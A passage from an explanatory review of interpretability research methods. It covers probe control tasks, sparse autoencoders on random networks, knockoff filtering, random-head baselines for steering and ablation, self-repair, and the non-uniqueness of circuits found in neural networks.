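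The two probes on the first layer are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network probe can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo has learned. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The last two rows show why failing to beat an untrained network is weak evidence of absence. ELMo's second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points, and with the neural-network probe it scores 0.1 points below it. But words are harder to identify from the second layer than from the untrained network, as its lower score on random tags indicates, and the probe still finds the real tags equally well. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must be using something the layer gained in training, even though accuracy alone might suggest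 that the layer encodes nothing about parts of speech.

Control tasks can also mislead, because the random tag depends only on the word and the activations identify the word. A probe's success on random tags can therefore come from the activations, but the selectivity measure attributes all of it to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model and found that it got 74.48% of random tags right. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by this measure, although other experiments in the same study suggested the opposite.

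Researchers still use control tasks, and some now design them to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Patches from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

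### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A probe tests for a property the researcher chooses in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a set of candidate features from the activations. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all zero, and its decoder approximates the activation by adding up one direction for each active feature. Researchers then often ask a language model to describe what makes a feature active, and score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text.

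In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and 32 features could be active at once. They did the same with three kinds of random network: models with all weights replaced by noise of the same mean and variance, models with everything except the trained embeddings randomized, and the original models before their first training step. As a negative control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

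They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, they gave a language model passages with certain tokens marked and had it judge, from the feature's description alone, whether the marks were on tokens that activated the feature. For the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance.

In layers 0 to 16 of the largest model, the ten randomly sampled features on display averaged 0.92 for the trained network, 0.83 for the random network with trained embeddings and 0.51 for the negative control. Ten features are too few to establish the gap between the first two averages, but both are far above the control.

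Many features of the random network respond to a single word. One is active on "record" and scores 0.97. Another is active on the ending of words such as "undaunted" and "haunted", and it scores 0.93 even though its description is wrongly about the token "ol". Joshi and colleagues explain that even a correct description only distinguishes the contexts in which a feature is active from those in which it isn't, and does not confirm that the feature has any causal role.

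The features of trained and random networks differed in a way that the average scores didn't show. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, and some features combined a wide spread with a high score, which suggests that they respond to a meaning shared by several words. In random networks most features stayed tied to one or a few words. An auditor could use this measure to separate the two kinds of network, but a wide spread alone isn't a sign of meaning, since the negative control had it too.

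Random networks may give interpretable features because text is itself sparse, in that any given word or topic is absent from most sentences. If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of many, multiplying it by a random matrix gives another sum of a few directions, and an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

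Earlier experiments had found the opposite. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2023 that description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and another group found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random networks among their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as models grew. They suspect that chess differs because useful concepts, such as a fork by a knight, need not be rare in the way that words are. One could also argue that a random network carries out a simple computation, passing on which words are present, and that the autoencoder's features describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues allow for this. Although they first gave the study a more provocative title, which said that sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialised transformers,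 they claim only that a high average score doesn't establish that autoencoders learn more from trained networks, which they may still do.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network but made part of the autoencoder random. One version has fixed random decoder directions, one has a fixed random encoder, and one has decoder directions that are trained but kept close to their random starting points. On a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, these versions scored close to the fully trained autoencoder on four standard measures.

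| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are only partly random, because each still learns something. The third version requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which still allows a learned component perpendicular to it of up to 0.6 of the direction's length. That is large compared with the similarity between two unrelated directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions, which is typically about 0.02. The results are strong evidence that the four measures don't prove features are good, but weaker evidence that the features themselves are arbitrary.

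In a second experiment, which amounts to a positive control, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth type, which Heap and colleagues had used for most of their experiments, recovered 43%. An auditor who searches an autoencoder's features for a rare concept and doesn't find it therefore has only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

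### Decoy features and an empty list

An autoencoder returns its full list of features for any network. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applies a filter that can reject the whole list. It uses knockoffs, which are decoy features built to have the same correlations as the original ones but no link of their own to the label. The filter is meant to limit the false discovery rate among the features that pass.

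The experiment concerned sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Of the 32,768 features in an autoencoder for one layer of Pythia-70M, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity and generated a decoy for each from the features' correlations and random noise, without using the labels. A single classifier then learned to predict sentiment from all 1,024 features and decoys. Each real feature received the score

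W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its decoy|

A real feature that contributes nothing is interchangeable with its decoy, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have W at or above t. The filter picks the smallest threshold t at which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

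where q is the false discovery rate that the user will tolerate. If 40 features score above some threshold and 3 score below its negative, the ratio is 4/40, which just meets a limit of 10%. If no threshold meets the limit, the filter returns an empty list.

The added 1 makes this happen reliably. Suppose none of the 512 features is related to sentiment. Without the 1, the filter would return at least one feature whenever the largest score was positive, which is about half the time. With the 1, the filter must find at least ten features to return any at q = 10%, because the best possible ratio for nine is 1/9, which is too large. Since every feature it returns in this case is a false positive, keeping the expected share of false positives to at most 10% means that it returns a non-empty list at most 10% of the time.

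The same rule makes the filter unsuitable for finding a single site. If only three features carry the information, the filter can't return just those three at q = 10%, however strong they are. The filter may also miss both of two features that duplicate each other, although either would be enough, because in the standard theory of knockoffs a feature counts as useful only if it adds information beyond all the others.

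In Enkhbayar's experiment, 129 of the 512 features passed the threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the other 75% doesn't follow, because the filter limits false positives, not how many real features it misses. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative scores as signs of misleading features, but the method relies on useless features producing such scores by chance.

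The 10% limit is an average over repeated experiments, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 are false. It also holds only if the decoys are realistic. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, so they are almost never zero, whereas autoencoder features are exactly zero most of the time. The third-highest scorer, for example, was active on only about 5% of inputs, so a decoy of this kind isn't interchangeable with it. Shuffling the sentiment labels and rerunning the filter many times would test how much this matters, since a working filter should then return an empty list in at least 90% of runs.

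A feature that passes the filter is associated with sentiment, but training may not have created it. A feature in a random network that responds only to the word "terrible" could also pass. To find out what the model has learned about sentiment, a researcher would need to run the filter on random networks too and compare how many features pass.

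## Attention heads named by a tool against heads picked at random

Enkhbayar's filter doesn't test whether the network uses the features that pass. Researchers usually test this by editing the part of the network that a tool picked out. If the behaviour changes as expected, they count that as evidence that the tool found the right part. Wang and Veitch measured how strong this evidence is by searching for the best possible edit at the attention heads a tool had picked and also at random heads.

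### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

The model was Alpaca-7B, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention, uses probes to pick 16 heads and computes a fixed vector for each. The vector is the head's average activation over truthful answers minus its average over untruthful ones, scaled by how much the head's activations vary in that direction. While the model writes an answer, the method adds a multiple of this vector to the head's output at every token.

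Wang and Veitch made this edit at the 16 probed heads and at 16 random sets of 16 heads, over a range of strengths. Language models trained as judges scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, because a model can avoid false answers by declining every question. The main measure was the product of the two average scores. Edits at the probed heads scored higher than edits at random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. In earlier tests by the method's designers, editing all 1,024 heads worked no better than editing the 16.

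The comparison favours the probed heads because the probes and the edits come from the same activations, so the evidence that truthfulness is located in particular heads is weaker than it looks. Where a probe is inaccurate, the average activations for truthful and untruthful answers are hard to tell apart, so the edit vector is mostly noise. An edit at such a head can fail even if a better vector would have worked.

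### Finding the best edit

To find better vectors, Wang and Veitch used IPO, a technique for training models on pairs of better and worse answers. They had 6,560 training pairs, each with a truthful and an untruthful answer to the same question. For each pair, let

g = log(new / old probability of the truthful answer) − log(new / old probability of the untruthful answer)

Here g is how far the edit shifts the log-odds towards the truthful answer. Training minimises the average of (g − 1/(2τ))². Wang and Veitch tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which give targets for g from 5 down to 1, so the edit should multiply the odds by between about 150 and 2.7. Because the target is finite, training doesn't favour ever-larger shifts that would damage the rest of the model's behaviour.

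The next step limits the edit to chosen heads. In each layer, let o be the outputs of all 32 heads placed end to end, and let W_h be the matrix that carries head h's output into the model's running total. The edit adds this to the total:

⟨a, o⟩ × (sum of W_h b_h over the chosen heads)

Training sets the vectors a and b_h. Each b_h has the same role as the fixed vector in the simple edit, and b_h is zero for every head outside the chosen set. The scalar ⟨a, o⟩ sets the strength of the edit, which can vary from token to token because it depends on the activations. The edit is a restricted form of LoRA, a method of fine-tuning a model by training relatively few parameters.

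Wang and Veitch first trained the edit without restricting it to particular heads. It achieved a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than the simple edit, so the earlier failure to gain anything by editing all the heads was due to the simple edit. When they restricted the trained edit to the 16 heads selected by probing, it did about as well as the unrestricted one. But it often did equally well on the same random sets of heads that had done so badly under the simple edit.

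Wang and Veitch also trained a separate edit at each of 24 heads drawn at random, because 16 heads might give an edit too much freedom. Edits at five of the 24 matched fine-tuning the whole model, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the 24 are representative, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such heads is 7% to 42%, or roughly 70 to 430 of the 1,024.

This also explains the result for sets of 16. If 21% of heads are enough on their own, a random set of 16 has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.79¹⁶) of containing at least one of them. If the other heads in the set do no harm, nearly every random set should succeed.

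### Is truthfulness distributed, or is editing a poor test?

Wang and Veitch conclude that the simple edits give no evidence for localization and that truthfulness does not appear to be localizable. The first conclusion follows from the experiment, but whether the second follows depends on what localization means.

The claim could mean that the behaviour can be controlled from only one place, which the five single heads refute. It could also mean that the unedited model computes truthfulness in a few heads, which the experiment hardly tests. Every head writes to a running total that later layers read, so a well-chosen vector could plausibly steer the model from many places, whether the model's own computation is in the 16 heads, distributed over hundreds, or stored in redundant copies. A successful edit is about equally likely in all three cases, so it shouldn't change an auditor's opinion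 about which one is true.

As Wang and Veitch describe them, the single-head edits restrict b to one head but leave a unrestricted. The strength ⟨a, o⟩ therefore depends on all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit that writes through one head can use information about truthfulness from the other 31. Restricting a as well would make the test stricter.

The probed heads' only remaining advantage after the trained edits was slightly better multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed list of true and false answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for the model's knowledge, as opposed to its writing, but they don't regard this as rigorous evidence.

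Two further experiments would help to separate the explanations. The first would remove the named heads' contributions and check whether truthfulness falls further than when random heads' contributions are removed. The second would run the trained edit on a network where researchers have planted the behaviour at a known site. If edits at random heads succeed there too, editing cannot distinguish the planted site from other heads. Either way, as Wang and Veitch point out, an auditor could not monitor truthfulness by watching only the 16 heads, because a change in an unrelated part of the network can alter the behaviour.

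### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues ran into a similar problem with stored facts in their 2023 paper *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which examined causal tracing, a form of activation patching used to look for where a model retrieves a fact. In one example, the model GPT-J is given a prompt about which city the Space Needle is in, and assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy run, one token and a few neighbouring layers at a time. The tracing effect at that token and those layers is how much of the probability of "Seattle" the copying restores.

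An editing method called ROME changes the weights of one layer's perceptron so that the model gives a new, false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. Its designers chose layer 6 of GPT-J because causal tracing, averaged over many facts, pointed to the early layers. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that the model knew and checked whether edits to a fact worked better in layers where that fact's tracing effect was larger. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

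These correlations are weak evidence against causal tracing, because the edits worked almost everywhere. On average they achieved 99% of the largest possible change at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to predict. Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to study where a model stores facts. They object to using it to choose where to edit, and note that a successful edit doesn't show whether the same change could have been made elsewhere. They also tried an editing task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer when the subject was noisy. The tracing effect was related to success on this task, but the choice of layer predicted success much better.

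*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing effects with editing success across layers in models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Three localization methods agreed closely about Dream, but editing worked over a much wider range of layers than the ones they picked out. The low correlation therefore came from how widely editing worked, and the localization may have been correct.

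Tracing itself can be unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16 with one wording of the prompt, layer 12 with a second and layer 20 with a third. A tool that returns only the layer with the largest effect would give three different answers without warning. If it compared several wordings, it could report that the fact has no stable layer.

### Masking and steering the same heads

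A direct way to check whether editing distinguishes heads that matter from heads that don't is to edit heads the model is known to need. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) did this in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. Researchers often look for the heads that handle visual information by ranking all heads by how much attention they pay to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag ran two tests on the top 100 heads from each of 12 variants of this ranking.

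Masking stops the heads from attending to the image and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls, so it tests whether the model needs them. Steering forces the heads to attend to one part of the image and measures whether the answer changes to match. Like the truthfulness edits, it tests whether the heads can control the output. For each set, Kadir and Sonntag drew at least 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the original.

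The masking results depended mainly on where in the text the ranking measured attention. The four sets ranked by attention from the prompt's last token did no better than random heads (p at least 0.24). Two sets ranked by attention from the words of a request such as "Find the truck" were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. Under steering, no set beat its random controls (p at least 0.14). The set that the model needed most scored 0.148, compared with an average of 0.147 for its random controls.

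Heads can therefore be necessary and still steer no better than random ones. This makes the success of random heads at steering truthfulness weaker evidence that truthfulness is distributed. The parallel is imperfect, because Kadir and Sonntag changed where heads attend, whereas Wang and Veitch added trained vectors. The steering was also extremely strong, and a pilot suggested that several of the sets do stand out from random ones at lower strength.

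### Heads that beat their controls

Two other 2026 studies compared selected heads with many matched random sets of heads and found clear differences. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) asked models questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese presenter, a white American presenter, or either for a talk on feng shui. Models lean towards choosing a person over answering "either" when one of the two belongs to the item's culture, and binding strength is the size of this lean. In each model, they selected two or three heads by their attention from the people to the cultural item, then cut the attention from the culturally related person to the item in those heads only.

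Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied small Pythia models early in training. A fully trained model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", but early in training the models briefly prefer "John", the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, they selected 21 of the model's 144 heads, which seemed to cause this preference. On new prompts, they replaced these heads' outputs at the last token with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated. They then measured how much the replacement raised the model's score for the correct name relative to the repeated one.

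| Heads and test | Effect for the selected heads | Effect for matched random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Visual heads, ranked from the last token: masking | −0.009 to 0.002 | Averages within 0.002 of zero; 20 sets each |
| Visual heads, ranked from "Find the truck" requests: masking | 0.116 and 0.126 | Averages within 0.002 of zero, standard deviation 0.007; 250 sets each |
| The second of those two sets: steering | 0.148 | Average 0.147; 20 sets |
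| Cultural binding heads, four chat models: cutting attention | Binding 12.3% to 23.5% weaker | Averages within 0.2% of no change, standard deviations 0.7% to 1.0%; 100 sets per model |
| Copying heads, released Pythia model: replacing outputs | +1.092 | −0.023 to +0.056; 200 sets |
| Copying heads, retrained Pythia model: replacing outputs | +0.319 | Up to +0.316; 200 sets |

None of the 400 random sets matched the cultural binding heads. The copying heads of the released model were also far outside the range of their controls. In a second, separately trained model with the same architecture, the selected heads only just beat the best of 200 control sets. On a stricter measure, which also required the right name to beat an unrelated third name, they scored +0.240, while at least one control set scored +0.250.

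Each selected set ranked first out of 201 on the main measure, so the p-value is 0.005 for both Pythia models. This p-value is based on rank and does not depend on the size of the gap between the selected set and the controls. Dahiya and Blondin publish the full range of the controls and describe the second set as unusual but not cleanly separated from them.

### Why one random draw is not enough

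Many studies compare the heads they selected with a single random set. Even if the selected heads are no different from random ones, they will beat that set half the time. More draws allow smaller p-values, as with random networks. Kadir and Sonntag had 12 sets to correct for, so they drew 250 random sets for the two strongest.

In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) measured how much random sets of attention heads can differ. Three audio models had to describe what one of six speakers in a recording talks about. By adding a constant to the attention scores of 100 selected heads, Das made the models describe whichever speaker was chosen on 90.7% to 99.0% of trials. Das then split the 100 heads into smaller groups and compared each group with random heads from the same layers.

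In a model called Ultravox, a group of 29 heads redirected the description on 38.3% of trials, while five random sets drawn for comparison did so on anywhere from 0.8% to 65.0%. The group looks 37.5 percentage points better than chance selection when compared with the weakest random set, but 26.7 points worse when compared with the strongest. In another model, Qwen2-Audio, five random sets of 34 heads ranged only from 13.3% to 15.8%. Das reports that one difference in the study had the wrong sign until four more sets were drawn.

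The usual error bars don't reveal this problem because they show how much a result would change with other test items. With 120 independent trials, a success rate of 38.3% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, however the random heads were chosen. The variation between random sets was several times larger, and testing one set on more recordings would not reduce it. Das therefore gives no such error bars for differences between selected and random heads, and lists every draw instead.

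The number of heads doesn't predict the variation either. Going from 29 heads to 71 cut the range from 64 points to 26 in Ultravox, but going from 34 to 66 in Qwen2-Audio raised it from 2.5 points to 16. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated its random control with eight more draws per model. The standard deviation across draws was only 0.4 percentage points in OLMo 1B, but in Pythia 1B the result depended mostly on which heads were drawn. The paper recommends a single draw where removing random heads has a small effect in one direction, but a researcher can't know whether a new model meets that condition without taking several draws.

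Variation among random sets matters less when the effect is very large. In Kadir and Sonntag's masking tests, any one of the 250 random sets would have led to the same conclusion. But under steering, single random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. Two earlier studies each validated a group of visual heads against one random set, and one of them used steering. Kadir and Sonntag point out that a single set cannot show where the selected heads fall within such a wide range.

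### What the random heads should match

A comparison with random heads can only rule out explanations that apply equally to those heads. Floro and Benedetto drew their random heads from the same layers as the binding heads, which rules out that any heads at that depth would have had the same effect. But they selected the binding heads because those heads attend from people to cultural items, and the random heads did not have to. If a random head does not attend along that link, cutting the link changes nothing. The comparison therefore leaves open whether other heads with equally strong attention along the link would have had the same effect.

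Floro and Benedetto also acknowledge some circularity, since they chose the heads for their ability to distinguish two kinds of prompt and then tested them on the same distinction. Cutting attention from the *unrelated* person to the item never significantly weakened binding, and strengthened it by 5% to 6% in the four chat models, a result that the selection did not favour.

Dahiya and Blondin used stricter controls. For each selected head, they looked for others in the same layer that were similar in six ways, including attention to each name, the size of the head's output and how directly it favoured the repeated name. Kadir and Sonntag repeated their masking test with random heads matched on attention to the image, and the strong results remained.

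The choice of control heads can change the conclusion. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), removing one selected head did 2.8 times as much harm as removing heads matched on the size or variability of their activations, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads matched on the size of their output weights. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) used control heads with a similar amount of attention from one image to another. In one comparison, these controls closed about 40% of the gap between the selected heads and random ones. In three others, they did about as well as random heads.

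Das points out that matching also has a limit. If a tool picks the 100 highest-scoring heads, no other 100 heads can have the same scores, so a control cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of being selected.

A control can also draw its random heads from within the selected set, to test whether a particular subset has more effect than the rest. Das found that 71 of the hundred heads selected in Ultravox were also among the top hundred in the text model it was built on. These shared heads redirected the description on 95.0% of trials, more than any of the five random sets from outside the hundred. But random groups of 71 from within the hundred averaged 91.7%. In a third model, SALMONN, such groups did better than the shared heads, by 86.4% to 77.5%. The experiment shows that the hundred heads differ from those outside the set, but not that the shared heads have more effect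 than the rest of the hundred.

Comparing against random heads can't correct for a faulty intervention, because the selected and random heads undergo the same one. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) removed each of GPT-2's 144 heads in two ways. The correct method acts on a head's output before the layer mixes the heads together. The naive method acts after the mixing, when no part of the output vector belongs to a single head. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057.

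### Better than random is not the same as localized

The heads a tool names can beat every random set and still carry very little of a behaviour. Suppose that 1,024 heads each contribute between 0.05% and 0.15% of a behaviour, spread evenly over that range, so that no small set of heads produces most of it. The 16 largest contributors together carry about 2.4% of the effect. Random sets of 16 average 1.6%, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points. If the measurements are precise, the top 16 will be about seven standard deviations above the random average and will beat every random set a researcher is likely to draw.

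In a further masking test by Kadir and Sonntag, on a grid of four photographs, two of the sets of attention heads ranked from the last token beat all 100 of their random controls but had less than 1% of the possible effect. They scored 0.004 and 0.001, whereas hiding the right photograph completely would have given 0.716. Sets ranked from the words of the question or from the model's answer had 25% to 53% of the possible effect.

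The cultural binding heads are an intermediate case. Cutting the attention in two or three heads removed at most 23.5% of the binding strength. Floro and Benedetto treat their figures as a lower bound, partly because later layers can compensate, and they found signs that some perceptron neurons also contribute. It would be fair to report that these heads contribute but that most of the effect is still unlocated. A tool could report this automatically by giving the heads' share of the total effect alongside the comparison with random heads, and by not calling the heads a "site" when that share is small.

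## Circuit discovery when several pathways each suffice

The cultural binding heads outperformed every random set of heads but accounted for less than a quarter of the behaviour. With redundancy, by contrast, each of several pathways can produce all of the behaviour. A circuit search will then usually return a circuit that works, without indicating that other circuits would work equally well.

### Two pathways, three faithful circuits

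*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X. The output, Y = A OR B, is 1 if at least one of the parts is 1, so it always equals X.

A circuit here is any subset of the two parts, and a researcher tests it by holding the other parts at 0. Let p be the probability that X is 1. The table gives each circuit's error rate on ordinary inputs and its output when the researcher forces A or B to be 1 while X is 0. The full network outputs 1 in both cases.

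| Circuit | Error rate on ordinary inputs | Output with X = 0, A forced to 1 | Output with X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | p | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, but {A} and {B} remain tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats them alike, including simplicity, must give {A} and {B} the same score.

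Forcing the parts to take particular values does distinguish the candidate circuits. The circuit {B} leaves out A, so it wrongly predicts 0 when A is forced to 1, and {A} likewise wrongly predicts 0 when B is forced to 1. Only {A, B} matches the network every time. This is an interchange intervention, which sets a part to the value it would have had on a different input, here X = 1.

Whether forcing A changes the output depends on the value chosen. Forcing A to 0 never changes the full network's output, because B still carries X. This rules out {A} as the circuit, since {A} alone would then output 0 when X is 1. But it doesn't distinguish {B} from {A, B}, so it doesn't show that A has any effect. If the output were "A and B" instead, forcing A to 0 would change the output and forcing it to 1 would not. A researcher who doesn't know how the pathways combine therefore has to try both values.

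Common tools go wrong on this network in two ways. A tool that disables each part separately and records the damage scores both A and B at zero, as if neither mattered. A search that prunes one part at a time, as ACDC prunes connections, removes whichever of A and B it tests first, because the output doesn't change, and then has to keep the other. The circuit it returns therefore depends on the order of testing.

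If the researcher has tested only ordinary faithfulness, the right report lists every circuit that fits, as in "A suffices and so does B". If there are too many to read, a summary could list which parts belong to all of the fitting circuits, to some of them and to none. In this example, no part belongs to all three circuits. An auditor can monitor X by reading A alone, but has to disable both A and B to remove the behaviour.

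### How compensation hides a site

Both pathways in the example are always active. In a language model, one part can also contribute more after a researcher disables another. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured in two ways how much each layer mattered for the model's leading answer.

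A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the answer's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) when all later layers are held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the logit when the researcher replaces the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recomputes the later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one might expect it to be at least as large because replacing a layer's output also deprives later layers of that input.

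The later layers were compensating. In one example, disabling the attention heads in layer 18 made the heads in layer 20 contribute more. Some late perceptrons that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly contributes 2 points would appear to contribute only 0.6, and a search that keeps only parts with an effect above 1 would discard it.

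McGrath and colleagues add that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, ablation is most likely to understate the importance of the components that an auditor most wants to find.

They also give a toy model in which an ablation effect of zero can have two causes. Suppose one part sends a value u to the output and a later part adds a correction. Under self-repair, the correction is zero while the first part works and u once it is disabled, so the output is always u. Under erasure, the correction always cancels whatever the first part sends, so the output is always zero. The first part has the same direct effect in both cases, and disabling it leaves the output unchanged, but it produces the intact network's output only under self-repair. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by looking at the correction while the first part is working.

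These experiments disabled whole attention layers, so they don't show which individual heads compensate. The cause of the compensation is also unknown. This model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

Compensation was usually incomplete, so ablation still gives some signal. A low ablation score supports reporting that a part is not necessary, but not that it is not involved. A tool could show the direct effect beside the ablation score and flag any part whose direct effect is much larger.

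### Listing every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed all the faithful circuits in networks with only a few neurons, which no one can do for a large language model. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found that 85 gave the right answer on all the test data.

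Next, they looked for logic gates that the neurons in each circuit could be computing. They chose a threshold for each neuron, counted activations on one side as 1 and on the other as 0, and checked whether the result matched a gate. Often more than one threshold worked. In another XOR network, one neuron computes NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) with a threshold of −0.003 and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0) with a threshold of 0.321. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

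Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. They tested each placement of those steps with interchange interventions and scored it by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms on the main example and found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. Interchange interventions single out one circuit in the two-pathway example, but here they don't determine which algorithm the network uses or which neurons carry it out.

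As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The medians leave out networks in which the search found no valid explanation. Those networks had still learned their gates, so an empty result meant only that the mechanism didn't take any form the search allowed.

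Larger networks may be less ambiguous if they are trained on more tasks. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per network, although the decline stopped at about four gates. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones was still ambiguous, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. Adding one harmless connection to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit, just as {A} and {A, B} count as two. Some interpretations differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs. The circuit test also compares only the final answers, 0 or 1, so a stricter comparison of the raw outputs might reject some circuits. Even so, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and some of the competing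 algorithms involve different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this as a case of a method explaining a random network, but it is a weak example. Méloux and colleagues looked only at random networks that happened to compute a logic gate, and they give no counts. These networks contain a mechanism for the gate, even though training didn't put it there. A better null would be a random network that computes none of the gates, where the search should return nothing.

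### Tests that a circuit can fail

A circuit search typically returns a circuit and a faithfulness score, and the user must judge whether the score is good enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposes three tests with definite outcomes, one for each property of an ideal circuit. Such a circuit does the task as well as the full model, removing it eliminates the model's ability to do the task, and it contains no unnecessary connections.

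| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (behaviour preservation) | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | How far the observed share is from 50% |
| Independence (localization) | With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores | HSIC, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships, compared with its value after shuffling the scores |
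| Minimality | Removing a given connection changes the circuit's score more than removing a useless one does, in over 90% of comparisons | The share of comparisons in which it does |

To obtain "useless" connections for the minimality test, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and assume that those paths do nothing. They test each connection with a Bonferroni correction, and the circuit fails if any connection turns out to be unnecessary.

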